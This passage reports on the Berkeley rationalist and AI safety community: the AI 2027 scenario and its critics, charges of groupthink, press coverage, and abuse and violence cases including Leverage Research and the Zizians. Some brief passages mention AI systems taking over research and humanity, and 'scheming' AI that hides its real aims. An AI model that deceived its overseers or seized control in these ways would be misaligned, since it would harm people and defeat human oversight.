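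*AI 2027* reached more people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Scott Alexander and others and published it in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over AI research and speed it up until AI far surpasses people. Readers choose between an ending in which the race continues and humanity dies out, and one in which a slowdown prevents this. By the end of the year, the site had about 10 million page views, and the US vice president had read the scenario. Habryka estimated that around 100 million people had seen or read something about it. Lightcone built the site and claims about 30% of the credit, though Kokotajlo's team puts Lightcone's share nearer 15%.

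Habryka thought the scenario's dates were too early, its happier ending was far too optimistic, and some of its forecasting models were too complicated for even their authors to understand. On the EA Forum, another critic complained that the authors had put made-up numbers into a simple model and presented the frightening result as a forecast. According to this critic, the authors' defence was that a bad model is better than none, but the critic replied that it can be worse because it looks rigorous.

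The authors have continued to revise their forecasts. In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which reported that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

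### The groupthink argument

The critic's complaint about *AI 2027* is a small part of a wider worry that people in the hub believe these arguments partly because their friends do. A young researcher in Berkeley might decide that a popular line of work is a dead end. The people who judge her next grant may be friends of those doing that work, and she may share a house with one of them. She could lose money, friends and standing on the forum if she spoke up, so she might say nothing. If others do the same, newcomers see clever people who all appear to agree.

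Under Bayes' theorem, the community's favourite rule, agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each informed person who agrees doubles the odds in its favour. Five people who reached the same view separately would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If four of them had simply taken it from the fifth, the odds should be 2 to 1, or about 67%.

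*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how closely people in the field are connected. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a small circle of like-minded donors paid for much of the field's training. Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, founded the research group that later produced METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He later led safety at a US government AI centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People in the field told Transformer that they generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Transformer also disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

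Personal ties affect hiring too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. To join the Alignment Forum, people need the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish at machine learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

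Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing old methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. A 2025 paper compared studies of "scheming" AI, which hides its real aims, with the ape language research of the 1970s, when hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. It also noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the scheming papers.

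Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the wider field through its forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which they argue reinforce one another. A student might find the forums through a university club, choose a career on their advice, and then do research that the same forums discuss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up their point that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check the work without knowing the people who did it.

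*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) looked for insularity in who writes papers with whom. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, wrote mostly with others in their own field, and only fragile links connected the two groups. The analysis of authors excluded everyone with a single paper. The study covers safety research everywhere, so it can't show that Berkeley is more closed than other places.

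Defenders point out that rationalists argue with each other constantly and in public. Krueger published his criticism on LessWrong, and Habryka criticised *AI 2027* in the same appeal that asked donors to reward Lightcone for it. Members also disagree about the central question. Yudkowsky thinks that building superhuman AI with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. This is good evidence that members don't simply obey, but weaker evidence that they hear from people who reject the community's starting assumptions. One EA Forum user complained that many effective altruists had never heard the argument that larger language models won't lead to AGI. Recent progress has made that argument harder to defend, but people should still have known about it.

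The community's forecasting record is also better than most. LessWrong users took AI, cryptocurrency and Covid-19 seriously before most people did. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, said that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on the site, might have had the best record on AI since about 2019. Habryka compiled his list of successes in hindsight, but he also listed failures, such as treating politics as unimportant and overestimating how uncontrollably Covid would spread. He ran a simulated portfolio based on popular investment comments on LessWrong. It gained 80% in the first year, but he then forgot about some options and lost most of it.

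Speed is another defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. People who trust each other can share a result the same day. This explains why researchers share results before peer review, but not why they would never submit them for review later.

The field has also grown well beyond Berkeley. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong analysis, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programmes. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. New funders make it easier for someone to disagree with Coefficient Giving and still find work. But many newcomers learn the subject from the same essays, so the field can grow much faster than the number of independent opinions in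 it.

### How outsiders have portrayed the community

Kokotajlo has donated to Lightcone but has worried about how the community looks. He wrote that politicians might take the danger seriously only if they heard about it from esteemed professors, and that "nerdy weirdos like many of us" could do more harm than good as the best-known people warning about it.

In 2019 the British science journalist Tom Chivers published *The AI Does Not Hate You*, an early book about the community. A rationalist had told him that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Chivers took seriously both the community's arguments and the accusation that it was a cult, and came away largely sympathetic.

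A dispute with The New York Times left many rationalists deeply suspicious of journalists. In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, after the reporter Cade Metz told him that a planned article would give his full name. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names, said that this could harm his patients and put him in danger. He started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021 and revealed his surname, Siskind, himself. The article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, appeared a few weeks later. It presented the blog as a window into how people in the technology industry think, and said that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, a writer known for linking race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, in a post unrelated to race.

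Metz returned to the subject in August 2025 with *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, which treated the movement as a kind of faith and Lighthaven as its gathering place. By then the press had also reported on allegations of sexual misconduct and on the Zizians, a violent splinter group.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 drew far more attention to all of this. Huamani (2026) reports that he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought neither was acting responsibly. His post on X said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Coxon said he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested. Hubinger wrote within hours that Coxon was right about what his colleagues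 believed. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, Duncan reports, while Musk called the affair a psychological operation.

Ben Goertzel, who develops AI and was once research director of the Singularity Institute, alleged in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and that an organised EA network had helped him publicise his resignation. If Goertzel is right, the popular story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work is misleading. Coxon's warning could still be true, though, and he left before his shares vested, which is hard to explain as a way of making money.

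Other writers asked why the community should have any say in policy. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compared AI safety to a world in which governments ignore aviation engineers and pay bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. The comparison works only if the danger from AI is equally far-fetched, which is the point in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, called everyone else in the field a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that government institutes and university departments now do much of the work, often with no connection to Berkeley.

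## How the community has handled misconduct and abuse

Berkeley had too few neutral people to hear complaints, so in 2017 CFAR appointed the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee. The panel, which lasted about a year, was supposed to hear disputes independently and advise CFAR on whom to keep away from its events.

### Brent Dill and the disputes panel

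Brent Dill began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a Berkeley group house in 2014. He helped organise a solstice celebration and a camp at the Burning Man festival, took part in two CFAR workshops, and worked or volunteered at three other CFAR events. In January 2018 a former partner told the panel that he had been abusive. In April the panel advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed, having seen only a summary that left out the abuse allegations to protect privacy.

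In September 2018 three posts on Medium described repeated violations of consent and lasting harm. The panel responded by emailing details of its investigation to people in the community. The email named the accuser, who had trusted the panel to be discreet, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later CFAR apologised, disbanded the panel and banned Dill until a better process could review the case. CFAR called the ban a precaution and said it was not judging whether the allegations were true.

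In March 2019, CFAR wrote that it considered the allegations against Dill credible and believed he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. Dill did not respond when Bloomberg asked him for comment in 2023.

In its account, CFAR was unusually frank about its own mistakes. The panel's report had repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word, and CFAR's leaders admitted they should have noticed that it read like a press release for him. The panel had not looked into how to investigate abuse, including when to contact other former partners to check for a pattern. Nobody had searched online for Dill's old writings, which might have shown that several earlier communities had expelled him. Staff who found him manipulative had kept him out of some events but had no consistent policy. He had told several of them that he wanted to take control of CFAR, which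 they took as an unwanted offer of help.

The worst lapse involved a 2017 summer programme for high school students, where CFAR let Dill assist. He invited a student under 18 to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe they were harmed. CFAR then kept Dill away from its youth programmes but not its other events. CFAR said it knew of no serious harm from his contact with it, though many people had met him at its events or trusted him more because he was there.

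One reader complained that CFAR had revealed as little as it could and said more only under public pressure. The March account's main author replied that its writers had spent many hours looking for bias in their own work and had shown drafts to friends who would be blunt. A second critic accepted that the account was candid in the end, but objected that it had taken six months. This critic argued that CFAR must have known in September about Dill's work at its events, his friendships with staff and the summer programme, and that leaving them out had made its mistakes look milder. The critic also noted that CFAR's 2019 progress report at first did not mention the case. CFAR then added that it had reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies, without saying exactly how, and the critic suggested bringing in an outside reviewer. CFAR first said that the panel had not known of the behaviour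 in the posts, but later said that the panel had received most of what was in the first post.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. It was separate from CFAR and MIRI, with its own leader, staff and psychological theories, but it belonged to the same social world and ran some of the first effective altruism conferences. Its members worked on their own minds, hoping to become capable enough to change the world. The original group broke up in 2019, when most of them left.

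In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an account of her time there, parts of which Jessica Taylor quotes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Curzi wrote that the supervisor who recruited her had called Geoff Anders, Leverage's founder, possibly the best philosopher who ever lived. She also wrote that the plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people" turning themselves into Elon Musks. By her account, trainers did intimate psychological work on people they lived with or made funding decisions about. Juniors were expected to open up to their superiors, and almost never the other way round. She wrote that some members came to fear that others had implanted demon-like processes in their minds, and that people who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. Curzi said she had symptoms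 of trauma afterwards and took years to trust her own judgement again.

Anders responded with a public letter expressing sympathy for people who had bad experiences, and Leverage opened an inquiry into its early years. Like CFAR, Leverage was in charge of examining itself. A former member whom Taylor knew gave Anders credit for closing the group once he realised he was out of his depth. The closure had hurt and shocked people, but it had stopped much of the harm from getting worse.

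### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

After Curzi's post, the writer Aella argued that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented the kind of problems it described. Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, thought this was clearly false and wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed large parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had needed psychiatric hospital care. In a separate case, a man who had attended several CFAR events became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and took her car.

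Taylor thought that working conditions had contributed. As MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, MIRI became so secretive that it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing a post on when AI might arrive, because they thought discussing the question could make AI come sooner. She wrote that after a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world, it was hardly surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could do it. People around MIRI and CFAR also practised "debugging", or helping someone find and fix a psychological obstacle, and senior people did much of it to junior ones. Taylor said she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret working there.

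Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that she had left out the most important cause. He said she belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. Alexander alleged that Vassar encouraged people to "jailbreak" themselves from a corrupt society through hard conversations and psychedelics. He also alleged that most or all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with Vassar's circle or with a group around someone called Ziz. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this and said he did not think Vassar had harmed anyone on purpose. After talking to Vassar, who denied the account, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017 and that Vassar had influenced some people in that part of the community, though he may not have been a central member of it.

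Taylor answered in December 2021 with *Occupational Infohazards*. An infohazard is information that could harm people if it spreads. She wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she knew Vassar well, and that friends in touch with him had sent her to hospital. Another person in the cluster said Vassar had advised her to take fewer drugs. At least two former MIRI employees who had little to do with Vassar or Ziz had also become psychotic. Taylor's own job had included thinking about whether a future AI might torture vast numbers of people, and during her illness she believed she had created hell. She guessed that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, but she thought blaming individuals made little sense when the causes were mostly structural.

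Soares believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her memories, but said she had misunderstood some of their conversations. For example, she described a plan for a small group to take over the world with the help of a limited AI. He said he had offered it as the best concrete idea he had, without much confidence that it would work, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor thanked him and linked to his comment from her post.

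Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. A CFAR colleague called this extremely misleading. A second colleague said that CFAR staff debugged one another rarely and voluntarily, that they often criticised CFAR openly, and that, as far as they knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had slept with a subordinate. Salamon agreed about the relationships and accepted that her comment had misled people. She guessed that an ordinary observer would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR. But she thought this colleague had understated the harm from debugging. An early member of CFAR's outer staff had left for a mental institution, and she thought debugging, job trials and work stress had plausibly played a part, along with a pre-existing condition.

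### What the votes measured

Taylor's first post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote her second post, the first had fallen to +61 and his comment had reached +382. She concluded that readers thought he had discredited her. Yudkowsky and others had said her post was misleading because it left out Vassar.

The shift shows how much one comment from a trusted writer can change how a forum treats a witness. It is weaker evidence of how many people changed their minds, because votes on LessWrong carry different weights and a fall of about 140 points could represent many readers or far fewer. Someone might also have voted against the post because they doubted Taylor's memory, thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair, or wanted more people to see Alexander's warning.

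Finding out what had made several people ill required dates, medical histories and interviews, and most voters had none of these, so their votes could not settle the question. Two people who had been psychotic and had talked with Vassar a good deal wrote that he was not the main cause. A third said that a fixation on Vassar had helped set off his illness, but that he had hardly spoken to Vassar and had mostly heard Vassar's ideas from others. These accounts make the simplest version of Alexander's theory unlikely, but the weaker version in his update is still possible.

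### The TIME and Bloomberg investigations

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME on sexual harassment and abuse within effective altruism, after interviewing more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described experiences ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Some of them said men had used the community's acceptance of polyamory to pressure them. Most of the women were anonymous, and TIME did not name the men they accused.

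A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek published Ellen Huet's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*. It dealt more directly with the rationalists, though its sources were eight women from across the overlapping communities of rationalism, effective altruism and AI safety. They described casual misogyny and influential older men who pursued much younger women. Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators said people then treated them as troublemakers and protected the men. Huet also retold the Dill case.

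The clearest consequence was in the effective altruism movement, where Owen Cotton-Barratt said he was the man in one of TIME's accounts, apologised and resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures UK. The charity, which then included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), commissioned an outside investigation. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, had known about the incident since 2021 and apologised for how she had dealt with it. In 2019 CFAR had named Wise as the contact for anyone who preferred to give feedback about the Dill case to an outsider. Her team at CEA began a project to learn more about women's experiences in the movement.

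Rationalists have no equivalent of that team. LessWrong's moderators deal mainly with what people post, and event organisers decide for themselves whom to exclude. Alexander, for instance, banned Vassar from his blog's meetups, and REACH banned him separately, for what Alexander called somewhat unrelated reasons. Organisers can act quickly under this arrangement, but someone excluded from one event can still attend another whose organiser hasn't heard about the exclusion.

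On both forums, some readers asked whether sexual misconduct was more common in these communities than elsewhere. Others complained that the articles blamed effective altruism for the behaviour of rationalists, or repeated old cases in which organisers had already acted. CFAR had banned Dill more than four years before Bloomberg's report. The question about frequency was fair, because interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common abuse is. But the women's complaint about how people treated them when they spoke up does not depend on the rate of abuse, and the Dill case supports it.

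### The Zizians

Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a computer engineering graduate and keen reader of LessWrong, moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She went to CFAR events, where she told people that the two halves of a brain could be separate people with different values and genders. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of one programme, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns.

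LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 several of them went to a CFAR event in masks to hand out pamphlets. According to Taylor, the campsite's administrators called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. A CFAR executive had called the police about the group before. Taylor had first heard that someone connected to CFAR had reported a gun, and wrote that the protesters didn't have one. She thought the protest was needlessly risky, but the response made her more afraid to speak out herself.

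Outsiders call the group the Zizians. LaSota rejects the name, and her lawyers deny in court filings that she and her friends formed a cult. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths, and nobody has yet stood trial for any of them.

The first was in Vallejo, California, in November 2022. Curtis Lind, who rented land to members of the group and had sued them over unpaid rent, said that several people, including Emma Borhanian, attacked him with blades. He shot and killed Borhanian. Prosecutors charged Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham over the attack and also over Borhanian's death, arguing that they had provoked the shooting. Dao's lawyer said his client was not guilty, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The court has scheduled the trial for January 2027, after delays over a defendant's fitness to stand trial. Someone stabbed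 Lind to death in January 2025, before he could testify. Maximilian Snyder is awaiting trial for the killing, and his lawyer did not comment for WHYY's story.

Richard and Rita Zajko died in their Pennsylvania home on December 31, 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murdering them. She has denied killing them and suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Keays reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) that the district attorney was certain Michelle had been in the house and arranged the deaths, but did not know who had helped her.

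The other two deaths came three days after Lind's, at a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors allege that Teresa Youngblut opened fire on David Maland, a Border Patrol agent. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed her companion, Ophelia Bauckholt, whom court papers call Felix. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. The defence claims that agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). It also questions the accuracy of the officers' accounts (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in the case for more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

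Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner reported people living in box trucks on the land. All three faced state charges over guns, drugs and trespassing. Zajko, who is also accused of supplying the guns used in Vermont, says the police arrested them to stop them from clearing Youngblut. Blank's lawyer argued that he should not be jailed for the company he kept, and he was released on bail in February 2026, as Associated Press' *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* (2026) reports. The state trial, due that month, was postponed to June, and in late June all three still faced the charges.

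LaSota also faces a federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive, which she has asked the court to dismiss under the Second Amendment. Authorities allege that she faked her death to avoid charges from the 2019 protest. None of these charges is for killing anyone. In June 2026 a judge granted her lawyers' request for an evaluation of her fitness for trial. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will now represent herself.

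### Did rationalist ideas cause the violence?

Some of the Zizians' ideas came from rationalist writing, including timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. If a blackmailer threatens only people who are likely to pay, someone who is sure to refuse will never be threatened. It can therefore make sense to be that kind of person, even though refusing would hurt them if a threat did come. The group is said to have read this as a reason never to back down from anything they considered wrong, whatever the consequences. Some members also tried to sleep with one half of the brain at a time, which in practice meant losing sleep, a known cause of psychosis.

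But thousands of people read the same essays, and very few of them joined LaSota. The community had also rejected the group years before anyone died violently. CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota, an anonymous rationalist had published a warning about the group's sleep experiments, and in 2021 Taylor and Alexander described it on LessWrong as a splinter group whose members had had breakdowns. These warnings are strong evidence that ordinary rationalists did not approve of the Zizians. They don't show that the community's ideas played no part, since a community can reject people who have taken its arguments too far. The warnings also did little for people already in the group, who regarded CFAR as corrupt and had no reason to listen to it.

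Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, offered a broader explanation in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan talked to people who had been in or near several such groups, including Leverage and the Zizians. In Brennan's view, the Sequences give the impression that anyone who learns to think properly can become brilliant and help decide humanity's future. This attracts people who want someone to transform them, which CFAR and LessWrong can't do. A small group with a confident leader may claim that it can. The groups that went most wrong were isolated and spent much of their time analysing each other's minds, while groups with practical work and outside friends usually stayed sane.

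This theory fits both Leverage and the Zizians, and explains why the same essays did most readers no harm. Like any theory built from a few disasters, it has a weakness, since other isolated, intense groups may have gone unnoticed. It also explains how people end up in such a group better than why a few of them allegedly killed. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed because he was due to testify against two of the group's members, a motive that can be understood without decision theory.
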